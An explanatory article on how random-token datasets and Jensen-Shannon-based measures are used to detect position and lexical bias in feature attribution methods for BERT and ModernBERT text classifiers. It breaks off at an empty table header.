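# Testing explanation methods on random token sequences and on natural text

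## Feature attribution and the difficulty of checking it

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of a model's input contributed to a prediction. In text, the parts are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and software usually displays the scores as highlights. Developers use these highlights to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence or on accidental patterns in its training data. But two methods can highlight different words for the same prediction, and ordinary text has no known correct scores to compare them with. Some researchers therefore use artificial text, such as random strings of a few tokens with random labels. Because no token in these strings carries information about the label, scores that consistently favor one token or position are biased. It is harder to determine how much such a bias tells us about real sentences.

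### From a sentence to a set of scores

A text classifier is a model that assigns text to classes. For example, it might label the sentence "Heavy rain caused floods." as "causal" or "not causal", depending on whether the sentence states a causal relation. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. This sentence has five: "Heavy", "rain", "caused", "floods" and the full stop. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. It then combines the embeddings through many layers of computation and outputs a score for each class, which a final function converts into probabilities.

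Most people build a text classifier by fine-tuning a pre-trained model, which has already learned general patterns of the language from a large body of text. They add a small output layer for the classes and continue the training on labelled examples of the task. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned two pre-trained models, first on random strings and then on natural sentences. The models were BERT, in a version with 110 million adjustable numbers, and its 2024 successor ModernBERT, with 149 million. Both models add a marker at each end of the input. These markers also receive attribution scores, which Kamp and colleagues discard before the analysis.

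Suppose the classifier gives the example sentence a probability of 0.95 for "causal". An attribution method might return scores of 0.05 for "Heavy", 0.10 for "rain", 0.25 for "caused", 0.06 for "floods" and −0.01 for the full stop. All numbers for this sentence are illustrative. The token with the highest score, "caused", is the top-1 token.

### How the methods compute the scores

The plain gradient method measures how fast the class score changes as the input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A large derivative at a pixel means that a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the same idea to word embeddings.

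An embedding has many numbers, so the gradient for one token is also a vector, and researchers have to choose how to reduce it to a single score. With embeddings of only two numbers, for example, the gradient might be (0.6, −0.8) for "caused" and (0.3, 0.3) for the full stop. The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values, gives 1.4 and 0.6. The L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, gives 1.0 and about 0.42. The mean gives −0.1 and 0.3, because the positive and negative parts of the gradient for "caused" nearly cancel, as they also do in a plain sum. Both norms therefore rank "caused" above the full stop, while the mean and the sum rank it below. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, measured the effect on BERT classifiers whose decisive tokens they had planted. The method put 87 to 100 per cent of those tokens at the top of its ranking with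 a norm, depending on the dataset, but only 34 to 46 per cent with the mean.

Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products:

scoreᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i and ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the class score with respect to it. The result can be negative, which marks a token that counts against the class, whereas a norm shows only the size of an effect. Bastings and colleagues credit this variant to *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014).

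A gradient describes the model at a single point, and that can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives x no credit for an output that x alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a blank reference input, moves in a straight line to the real input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

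IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In this formula, x is the real input, x′ is the reference input, i is one number within the input, and α is the fraction of the path covered. A token's score is the sum of the values for its embedding. The scores of all tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the classifier returns 0.50 for the reference input, the five scores for the example sentence must add up to 0.45, as they do above. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of zeros as the reference input. Others use the model's mask token, its padding token or its token for unknown words, and Bastings and colleagues found that the choice matters a good deal on BERT.

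LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no gradients. It removes random words from the sentence, records the classifier's output for each damaged copy, and fits a simple linear model that predicts this output from the words that remain. The weight of "caused" in the linear model is its score. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is a damaged copy, f(z) the classifier's output for it, z′ a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain, g(z′) the linear model's prediction, and π(z) a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. A further term limits the number of words in the explanation. Since the copies are random, a second run can produce somewhat different scores, a source of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

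SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. One adds the tokens to an empty input one at a time, notes how much the output changes when "caused" arrives, and averages that change over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the average as

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × (f(S with i) − f(S))

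where M is the number of tokens and the sum runs over every set S of tokens that leaves out token i. The scores again add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for the empty one. Five tokens have 120 orders and 32 subsets, but twenty tokens have over a million subsets, so practical versions approximate. Kamp and colleagues use one called Partition SHAP. Their full set of six methods consists of the five described here and a version of Integrated Gradients that they multiply by the input.

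### Disagreement

These procedures can give very different answers. In a film-review example from Bastings and colleagues, which uses a single BERT sentiment classifier, the token "eastwood" gets the highest score in the sentence from the plain gradient with the L2 norm, the lowest from gradient times input and from LIME, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier has tied certain names to a label could find that suspicion supported or refuted, depending on the method. Disagreement also appeared in a wider comparison by Krishna and colleagues, reported in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

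Some of this disagreement is legitimate and arises even when both methods are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs are 0 in the reference, and the real case has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value at every step of the straight path between the two cases. The Shapley average changes the inputs to their real values one at a time, in both possible orders. It gives half the credit to each input, because the output rises only when the second input changes, and each input is second in one of the orders. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two methods is correct, because the methods define importance differently. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution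 method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

That argument has limits. Developers want to know which tokens the model relied on, and most methods are presented as answering that question. A difference in definitions also doesn't explain why a method would score the first token highest in string after string, whatever the token is. Recognising this kind of fault requires separating the method from the model, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to do so. An odd score could come from the altered data in the test, a fault in the model or a fault in the method. For example, if the full stop in "Heavy rain caused floods." gets the top score, the method may be at fault. But if the causal sentences in the training data ended in full stops and the others did not, the classifier may really use the full stop, and the score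 would then be right.

### Why people cannot be the judges

Most readers would accept a highlight on "caused" and reject one on the full stop. They are judging plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, rather than faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at telling good predictions from bad ones, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its decisions.

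People also misread the highlights. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed laypeople 150 Wikipedia sentences with colour-coded words and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each had been to the model. They analysed ratings from 64 participants who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores. Ratings followed the colour, as they should, but in both groups they also shifted with the word's length, its grammatical relation and the colouring of adjacent words. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could raise the rating of a moderately coloured "York", while strongly coloured neighbours outside the phrase lowered it. The side on which a neighbour stood mattered, but the word's own place in the sentence had no significant effect (p = 0.18 and 0.19 in the two groups), and neither did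 its frequency. Kamp and colleagues therefore read the study loosely when they cite it as evidence that the position of highlighted words influences readers.

### Tests by deletion

The usual alternative to human judges is to delete tokens and watch the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two such measures. Call the whole input x, the highest-scoring tokens r (the rationale), and the model's probability for the class it predicted m. Then

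sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency is the drop in the classifier's probability when only the rationale is kept, so a value near zero means that the rationale alone is enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed, so a high value means that the prediction depended on it. If the classifier gives 0.95 to the example sentence, 0.90 to "caused" alone and 0.55 to the sentence without "caused", sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.40. Both are good results for a method that picked "caused". Kamp and colleagues use the same formulas, but their text swaps the two descriptions, so the formulas are the ones to follow.

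The measures capture information that agreement with people misses. For a classifier of film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, which are quantities inside the model that some researchers treat as importance scores. Attention agreed better with the passages that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But deleting the text that LIME selected lowered the predicted probability more, by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking.

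However, deletion may lower the probability because the remaining text is unlike anything in the model's training data. "Heavy rain floods." is a strange sentence, and "caused" on its own is hardly a sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection for altered images, and it applies equally to text. Deletion tests probably also favor LIME, because it computes its scores from deletions.

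### Control against realism

"Caused" may be the top-1 token because the classifier relied on it. But the method may also have a lexical bias, a systematic tendency to give high scores to certain words or word classes, in this case verbs. Or it may have a position bias, a similar tendency towards certain places in the input, such as the middle. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in real sentences, because meaning, word class and position all vary together. Random strings with random labels separate these factors, because nothing in the strings indicates the class, any token can appear anywhere, and the experimenter decides how often each one occurs. If the top-1 token still falls on the same word or position across thousands of strings, the meaning of the text cannot be the reason.

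Tests on random token sequences are less realistic, since nobody needs an explanation of how a classifier sorted random punctuation. A tendency that is visible when the model has no useful signal may also shrink or disappear once a word like "caused" provides a strong one. People use attribution methods on natural text, but natural text brings back all the rival causes that the random sequences removed. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the control in their design isolates the effect but also limits how far one can compare the result with less controlled settings.

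The word "baseline" can mean three different things in such a comparison. In experiments generally, it is the condition against which one checks a result. Here that is the trial on real sentences, and "natural-text comparison" is a plainer name for it. Sundararajan and colleagues use "baseline" for the reference input, the blank sentence from which Integrated Gradients starts. Kamp and colleagues use it for the no-bias reference, the distribution of top-1 tokens expected from a method with no preference. For random strings of 20 tokens, the no-bias reference for position is that each place should hold the top-1 token in 5 per cent of the strings.

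## How random-token datasets are built and what they control

The 5 per cent figure holds only if nothing in the data favors one position over another. Kamp and colleagues built three artificial datasets to meet this condition. Each has 8,000 strings for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Every string is 20 tokens long, which they describe as an average sentence length. They gave each string one of two class labels, assigned at random and in equal numbers.

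### The three datasets

The dataset called noun-det-period contains one noun, "table", one determiner, "the", and the full stop. Each of the 20 places holds one of these at random, so a token may occur many times in a string or not at all. An invented example is:

`the . table table . the the table . . table the . the table . table the the .`

Kamp and colleagues took the word classes from an earlier study of real sentences, in which attribution methods differed in how much they favored nouns, determiners and punctuation. If a method still favors a noun such as "table" in a random sequence, the noun's role in a sentence cannot be the reason.

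In period-comma, every token is a full stop or a comma:

`. , , . . . , . , , . , . . , , , . . .`

Some attribution methods tend to highlight punctuation. When a string has no ordinary words, such a method can only highlight one or the other of two punctuation marks, so a bias toward one of them is easy to see.

The strings in unique-punctuation contain each mark from a fixed set exactly once, in random order. The set includes brackets, an asterisk and a hash sign. A string might look like this, although the exact choice of marks here is illustrative:

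`] ; # ( ! _ , } " ? * . [ : ' - ) { / &`

The unique-punctuation dataset suits the deletion tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because deleting a mark removes it from the string altogether. In the period-comma example, deleting one full stop leaves ten others, so the classifier's output may hardly change even if it relies on full stops.

The datasets also differ in how many strings are possible. A 20-token string has 1,048,576 possible versions if each token is one of two, about 3.5 billion if each is one of three, and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ if the string is an ordering of 20 different marks. If full stops and commas are equally likely, about 8 of the 1,000 test strings in period-comma will also occur in the training set. Memorising them would not help a classifier, because the training and test copies get their labels independently.

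Such experiments also take little compute to repeat. Kamp and colleagues needed two to three minutes to fine-tune a model on one graphics card, and they trained ten versions of each model on each dataset.

### What the design removes

In an English sentence, the determiner comes before its noun and the full stop comes at the end, so a method that favored full stops and a method that favored the last position would often pick the same token. Random order removes this link between token and position. Some grammatical pairs still occur by chance. If the three tokens are equally likely, the pair "the table" occurs about twice in an average noun-det-period string, as it does in the example above. These pairs can fall anywhere, so they cannot explain a preference for a position, though they might help "table" stand out from the other two tokens.

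Random sequences also remove meaning, at least any meaning relevant to the task. In natural text, the word "caused" helps indicate whether a sentence is causal, but the meaning of "table" in a random sequence has no bearing on the label. The word keeps its associations from pre-training, but the sequence makes no statement for the classifier to recognise.

Fixing the length of the random sequences makes token positions comparable. In natural text, the twentieth token may be the last word of one sentence and the middle of another, and short sentences don't have one. Early positions therefore have more chances to hold the top-1 token. Length can also reveal the class. In the natural data that Kamp and colleagues use for comparison, causal sentences average 24.6 words and the others 18.4.

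Random order also gives every position the same mix of tokens on average. Token counts still vary between strings in noun-det-period and period-comma. In a string with 14 full stops and 6 commas, a method with no preference is more likely to pick a full stop, but such differences nearly cancel over 1,000 test strings. Token counts do not vary between strings in unique-punctuation, but the marks in a string are not independent, because any 19 of them determine the twentieth.

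The most important control is the random label, because real datasets contain clues to the class in unexpected places. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) gave text classifiers only stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of", and the classifiers still predicted the class significantly better than chance. A highlight on "the" may therefore be a correct explanation on natural text, but it cannot point to a real clue when the labels are random. The classifiers that Kamp and colleagues trained on random labels performed at chance level, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) between 0.33 and 0.55. A classifier that gives every string the same label scores 0.33 when F1 is averaged over the two classes, so some runs may have done this. In those runs, the attribution methods would have only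 small variations in a nearly constant output to explain.

### What the design leaves in place

BERT and ModernBERT start with embeddings from pre-training, so punctuation marks already have learned representations even when the strings are random. Rocca and de la Vega (2022) point out in *Evaluating the role of non-lexical markers in GPT-2's language modeling behavior* that transformers, the family of networks to which both models belong, encode punctuation and arguably benefit from the information. The embeddings can also affect the scores directly. Suppose two tokens have the same gradient, (0.2, 0.1), but the first has the embedding (1, 1) and the second has (2, 2). Gradient times input gives the first token 0.3 and the second 0.6. The method would score the second token higher in every string where both tokens had this gradient, only because pre-training gave it a larger embedding.

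Randomizing the tokens also leaves the model's position encodings in place. A transformer processes all tokens at once, so it needs extra information to tell their order. BERT adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding of the token there. ModernBERT rotates vectors inside the network by an angle that grows with position, so the interaction between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Kamp and colleagues thought this might reduce position bias. If BERT's learned vector for the first position strongly affects its output, a high score for the first token may be faithful to the model even though the position has no connection with the label.

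The start and end markers are a similar case. Kamp and colleagues drop the markers' scores only after the calculation, so each model still processes 22 tokens. Suppose the Integrated Gradients scores must add up to 0.10 and the start marker accounts for 0.08. The other 21 tokens share the remaining 0.02, and the top-1 token may score highest by only a tiny margin, which a count of top-1 tokens doesn't show.

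A tokenizer may not produce exactly 20 tokens. BERT's tokenizer separates every punctuation mark, but ModernBERT's uses a vocabulary of frequent character sequences, and such a vocabulary can include an ellipsis as a single token. If a tokenizer merged three full stops, the string would have 18 tokens and every later mark would appear two positions earlier. Putting spaces between the marks should prevent most of this, but anyone who rebuilds the datasets should still check the token count.

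The seed sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order in which the model processes the training strings. Random labels don't push different runs towards similar solutions as informative labels do on a real task, so Kamp and colleagues compare their ten runs to measure the effect of the seed. Each class has about 4,000 training strings, and in period-comma the share of full stops at a given position will typically differ between the classes by about one percentage point by chance. If all ten runs use the same training strings, as the description suggests, they could all learn the same chance difference, which would then look like a stable bias. Drawing new strings for each seed would prevent the runs from sharing such a difference.

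Software settings are easier to overlook. Kamp and colleagues computed their scores with the default settings of the Python library ferret (Attanasio and colleagues, 2022). In its development version, LIME replaces words with the mask token, a placeholder used to hide words during BERT's pre-training. It makes at most 5,000 altered copies of an input, less than half a per cent of the ways to mask a string of 20 tokens. For Partition SHAP, ferret uses a fixed seed and gives the start and end markers no score.

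Partition SHAP arranges tokens in nested groups and masks whole groups at a time. Unless the user supplies a grouping, SHAP's built-in text routine creates one, so a token's score can depend on which neighbours share its group. The routine also has an option to collapse a run of masked tokens into one, which shortens the string and shifts the tokens after it.

A default setting in a LIME program can create a lexical bias. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, which Kamp and colleagues did not use, splits text at every run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores, and only the pieces in between can receive a score. A period-comma string would leave nothing to score. In the unique-punctuation example above, only the underscore could receive a score, so it would always rank first, and this perfect lexical bias would come entirely from one line of code.

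### Are random strings too unfamiliar?

BERT was pre-trained on books and encyclopaedia articles, which don't contain strings of 20 random full stops and commas. The model may behave erratically on such a string, and a bias that appears there may not appear in ordinary text. Researchers call such input out-of-distribution. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) defines it as input that does not come from the distribution of the training data, or of the fine-tuning data if the model has been fine-tuned.

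Kamp and colleagues reply that their training and test strings come from the same distribution, and that full stops and commas are very common, so the models have normal embeddings for them. They also suggest that if the strings were unfamiliar, that might even help, because cues from pre-training would influence the result less.

The point about the shared distribution is correct by Hase and colleagues' definition. But a match between training and test data is useful because the model has learned from the training data how to treat the test data, and it learns very little from random labels. Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data. When the model has learned nothing from the data, its starting point and the seed have more influence.

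Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with the mask token and records the change in the output. Every altered input is a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. If the classifier gives "good" a 0.9 probability of being positive and gives the mask token 0.5, the importance of "good" is 0.4. If a different seed makes the mask token's output 0.8, the importance is only 0.1, although the classifier treats "good" exactly as before.

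The argument from common tokens is weaker. An embedding is only the input to the first layer, and each later layer combines a token with the tokens around it, so a sequence can be unfamiliar to the model even when its tokens are common. Some evidence suggests that token order makes a large difference to such models. Michael (2023) found that transformer classifiers detected general word-order errors in artificial Dutch data almost perfectly, although they were trained to do so.

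It is also unclear whether unfamiliar strings would weaken the influence of pre-training. If fine-tuning adds almost nothing, the model's behavior on a string must come mostly from pre-training and the seed. Hase and colleagues would regard this as a defect in an explanation, but it is closer to the purpose of the experiment for Kamp and colleagues, who want to know where the scores fall when the data give no reason to prefer one token. The objection therefore does not invalidate the test, but it makes it harder to attribute a bias to the method alone or to expect the same bias on real sentences.

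Kamp and colleagues also ran a statistical check for random noise. They simulated ten models whose top-1 tokens fall at random over the 20 positions, measured the average distance between the ten distributions, and repeated this a thousand times. The real runs differed from one another more than the simulated ones did, with p < 0.05 for every combination of model, method and dataset, so the differences between seeds are too large to be sampling noise. This doesn't answer the objection, because we would also expect large differences between seeds if the models had no consistent way of handling unfamiliar strings. The check also cannot detect the most stable kind of bias, one that is identical in all ten runs, because it would produce almost no distance between them.

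Methods that remove tokens create a further distribution shift. LIME and Partition SHAP run the classifier on copies of the test string that are full of mask tokens. Unlike the original string, these copies do not come from the training distribution. The plain gradient needs no altered copies, so a difference between it and LIME could partly reflect how the classifier reacts to masks. Deleting tokens outright also causes a shift, because every training string has exactly 20 tokens and a string of 19 is new to the model. The sufficiency test causes a larger change in length by reducing the string to a single token.

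Hase and colleagues compare several other ways to remove a token, including replacing its embedding with zeros, hiding it from the model's attention layers, and averaging the output over possible substitutes. Averaging is difficult on natural text because one has to estimate which words could have filled the gap. In period-comma, only a full stop or a comma could fill it, so the possible substitutes are known exactly. Swapping one for the other produces a string from the same distribution, with no mask and no change in length. The same approach works for noun-det-period. It fails for unique-punctuation because only the missing mark fits the gap, although one could exchange two marks.

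As a remedy, Hase and colleagues prefer to include altered inputs in training. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. On six text classification datasets, this made the models much more robust to removed tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. If the labels were random, the altered copies would contain no more information about the classes than the originals. But the classifier would have seen mask tokens in training, which would discourage confident predictions on inputs that contain them.

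Even a version with these repairs would cover only a small part of the range of possible random-token sequences. BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens allows nearly 10⁹⁰ different strings of length 20. The three datasets use a handful of very common English tokens, at equal rates and at one length. Rare words, longer strings or unequal rates might give different results. Kamp and colleagues warn that the combinations are potentially infinite, and that readers should not generalise from these three datasets to every controlled experiment with random token sequences.

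## Measuring a preference against a no-bias reference

A method always ranks some token first, so a single random string cannot reveal a bias. Kamp and colleagues therefore count where the top-1 tokens fall across a whole test set and measure how far these counts are from those expected from a method with no preference.

### From top-1 tokens to distributions

For each of the 1,000 test strings, Kamp and colleagues record the position of the top-1 token and its type, such as full stop or comma. They divide the counts by 1,000 to get a position distribution over the 20 positions and a lexical distribution over the token types. If a method picks the first token in 120 strings, the first entry of the position distribution is 0.12. If 600 of its picks are full stops and 400 are commas, the lexical distribution is (0.60, 0.40).

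Since no position is special in random strings, the no-bias reference for position is uniform, at 5 per cent for each position. The lexical reference is the frequency of each token type, because a method with no preference would pick types at that rate. All types in a dataset are equally common, so this reference is uniform too: a third each in noun-det-period, a half each in period-comma, and equal shares for the marks in unique-punctuation. Among the 20,000 tokens in the period-comma test set, chance would typically move the share of full stops by less than half a percentage point.

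Kamp and colleagues count only the top-1 token because they expect a single word to signal the class in their natural-text comparison. The same measures would work for the top five tokens or any other number. Ties need a rule because a program that returns the first of several equal scores would itself create a preference for early positions.

Measuring position and type separately hides any link between them. Suppose a method always picks either a period from the first half of a period-comma string or a comma from the second half. If it does each equally often and spreads its picks evenly within each half, both distributions match their references, even though the half a pick comes from determines its type.

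### Jensen-Shannon distance

To compare two distributions P and Q, one first averages them category by category, which gives a third distribution M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of two sums, which measure how far P and Q lie from M:

M = (P + Q) / 2

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ)

Here pₖ, qₖ and mₖ are the shares of category k, and a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The Jensen-Shannon distance (JS) is the square root of the divergence. Stewart (2019), in *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, equivalently defines the divergence as the entropy (a measure of spread) of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the two distributions.

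Each of the two sums is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure that could also be applied directly to P and Q. But it can be infinite when one distribution gives a category no share and the other gives it some, so a method that never picked the seventh token could be infinitely far from the uniform reference. It also depends on which distribution comes first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has neither problem. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, note that it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common, and that its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two distributions is never longer than a detour through a third. The upper limit of 1 requires base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, every distance would be about 17 per cent smaller.

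For the lexical distribution (0.60, 0.40) and the reference (0.50, 0.50), M is (0.55, 0.45). The two sums are 0.00735 and 0.00725, so the divergence is 0.0073 and the distance is 0.085. A split of 70 to 30 deviates twice as far from the reference and gives a distance of 0.17, which is also about twice as large.

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) interprets the divergence more intuitively. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two distributions, draws one category from the chosen distribution and reveals only the category. The divergence is the average information, in bits, that the category gives about how the coin landed. For the 60 to 40 split, one top-1 token gives less than 0.01 bits.

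Richter and colleagues calculate how many draws are enough to identify the distribution. With the best possible classifier, ln(1/ε) / (d ln 2) draws keep the error rate at or below ε, where d is the divergence. For an error rate of 5 per cent, 49 top-1 tokens are enough at a distance of 0.30, and 433 at a distance of 0.10.

The distance ignores the order of the categories. A method that splits its picks between positions 1 and 2 gets the same score as one that splits them between positions 1 and 20, even though only the first method has a clear preference for the start of the string.

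### The three measures

Kamp and colleagues build three measures from this distance. In the formulas, P with a run number is the distribution from one of the ten fine-tuned models, P without a number is the pooled distribution from all ten, a is an attribution method, and U is the uniform reference.

Bias-cons(a) = 1/45 × Σ JS(Pₐ⁽ʳ⁾, Pₐ⁽ˢ⁾), over the 45 pairs of runs r and s

Bias-agg(a) = JS(Pₐ, U)

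Bias-attr(a) = 1/5 × Σ JS(Pₐ, P_b), over the five other methods b

They calculate each measure separately for BERT and ModernBERT, for each dataset, and for position and token type.

Bias-cons measures how much the distribution changes with the seed, Bias-agg measures how far the pooled distribution is from no preference, and Bias-attr measures how far one method is from the others. The table illustrates the differences with invented extreme cases for the two token types in period-comma, without sampling noise.

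| Case | Method scored | Bias-cons | Bias-agg | Bias-attr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six methods always pick the full stop | any | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| All six pick the full stop in five runs and the comma in the other five | any | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| One method always picks the full stop, and five have no preference | the one | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| | each of the five | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Five methods always pick the full stop, and one has no preference | each of the five | 0 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
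| | the one | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

The name Bias-cons is misleading, because a high value means low consistency. A value of 0 can mean that no run has a preference or that all runs have exactly the same one. Kamp and colleagues describe 0 on the distance scale as "least divergent/biased", but for Bias-cons it means only least divergent. The measure also combines variation from the seed, which changes the model, with variation from the altered copies that LIME draws at random.

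An average over pairs can also hide a single unusual run. If nine runs have no position preference and the tenth always picks the first token, the nine distances that involve the tenth run are 0.92 and the other 36 are 0. Bias-cons is then 0.18, a value that moderate differences among all ten runs could also produce. Bias-agg is 0.14, even though nine of the ten runs are unbiased.

Kamp and colleagues point out that Bias-agg mixes the model's preferences with the method's. If BERT relies on the first token, a faithful method will have a high Bias-agg, but so will a faulty method that favors the first token whatever the model does. The uniform reference describes only what the data justify, and a model trained on random labels may rely on other things. Pooling can also hide a bias. In the second case in the table, every run has the strongest possible preference, but the preferences cancel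 and Bias-agg is 0.

Bias-attr is meant to separate a method's bias from the model's. Kamp and colleagues argue that if the model were the only source of bias, all methods would show the same bias for the same model and seed. Their biases differ, so at least some methods must add bias of their own. But methods that define importance differently can disagree about a biased model without any of them being faulty. Bias-attr also cannot detect a bias that all the methods share, whether it comes from the model or from a common fault. In the last case in the table, the unbiased method has the highest Bias-attr because the other five agree with one another.

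The score also depends on which methods are compared. Three of the six methods multiply gradients by the input in some form, so they may produce similar position distributions and lower one another's scores. A low score does not mean that two methods agree on individual strings. If one method picked every position equally often, and another always picked the next token to the right, wrapping from the last token to the first, they would disagree on every string but have identical position distributions.

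Kamp and colleagues also compare Bias-attr with Bias-agg. A scientific finding is more likely to be correct when different means confirm it, and they want to know whether explanations that differ from the majority are more likely to be wrong. If so, the method with the highest Bias-attr should also be the farthest from the uniform reference. But the two measures are not independent. By the triangle inequality, a method's Bias-attr must lie between its Bias-agg minus the average Bias-agg of the others and its Bias-agg plus that average. For example, a method with a Bias-agg of 0.50, compared with five that average 0.10, must have a Bias-attr between 0.40 and 0.60. When most methods lie close to the reference, if the same method ranks highest on both measures, that is largely a result of this arithmetic.

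### The floor set by sampling

A method with no preference picks each position about 50 times in 1,000 strings, but by chance one position may get 43 picks and another 58. Each deviation above or below 50 adds to the distance, so even an unbiased method scores above 0.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive the size of this effect for banks that check whether their credit-risk models still fit new data. If two samples come from the same distribution, the divergence between them is approximately

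JSD ≈ ⅛ Σ (p̂ₖ − q̂ₖ)² / pₖ

where p̂ₖ and q̂ₖ are the observed shares of category k and pₖ is its true share. This version uses natural logarithms, and its unit is the nat. If each sample has n observations, the squared difference averages 2pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n. Dividing by pₖ and adding up all K categories gives 2(K − 1)/n, so the expected divergence is

(K − 1) / (4n)

In *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2002), Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues had already approximated the mean, variance and distribution of the divergence in random sequences. Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked their own formula on 10,000 simulated pairs of samples with ten categories, and the average divergence of 0.0023 nats matched the prediction. They give the sample size as 500, but the formula predicts 0.0023 for a sample size of 1,000. They recommend at least five expected observations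 per category and at least 400 observations per sample, and the random-token test sets easily meet both conditions.

Kamp and colleagues do not report a floor for their measures. The floors below, and the ceilings after them, are original calculations for their datasets. For two runs with no preference, each with 20 positions and 1,000 strings, the expected divergence is 19/4,000, or 0.00475 nats. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.00685 bits, and the square root is 0.083, so the runs would lie about 0.08 apart. The uniform reference is also about 0.08 from a distribution in which one position has a share of 10 per cent instead of 5 and the others share the rest equally.

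The floor is lower for Bias-agg. The uniform reference is exact, so only one of the two distributions contains noise, and the expected divergence falls to (K − 1)/(8n). The pooled distribution also contains 10,000 top-1 tokens. If the 10,000 inputs are independent, the floor is about 0.02. They probably aren't, because all ten runs seem to use the same 1,000 test strings. If a method picked the same token from each string in every run, pooling would add no information, and the floor would be about 0.06.

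A known reference also makes real differences easier to detect. Stewart simulated a uniform distribution over 30 categories and a second distribution in which half the shares were 0.005 higher and half were 0.005 lower. The distance between the two distributions is 0.06 in base 2. A standard test detected the difference in 76 per cent of the simulations when it compared one sample of 1,000 observations with the known uniform distribution, but in only 41 per cent when it compared two samples of 1,000 with neither distribution known.

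One can also subtract the floor. Stewart does this with the jackknife, which recalculates the divergence with each observation left out in turn and estimates the upward bias from the changes. For two equal distributions, the corrected divergence averages about 0, so it is often negative. Because the distance is the square root of the divergence, anyone who applies this correction would have to report divergences instead of distances.

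### The ceiling

Bias-agg cannot reach 1 either. A distance of 1 requires two distributions with no category in common, and the uniform reference gives every category a share. The highest possible score belongs to a method that always picks the same one of K categories, and its divergence is

JSD = 1 + ½ [log₂K − (1 + 1/K) log₂(K + 1)]

The table gives the square root of this value for the datasets, along with the floors. The floors are square roots of the expected divergence, so they are slightly higher than the average distance.

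| Categories | Floor for two runs of 1,000 strings | Floor for 10,000 independent inputs against the uniform reference | Ceiling for Bias-agg |
|---|---|---|---|
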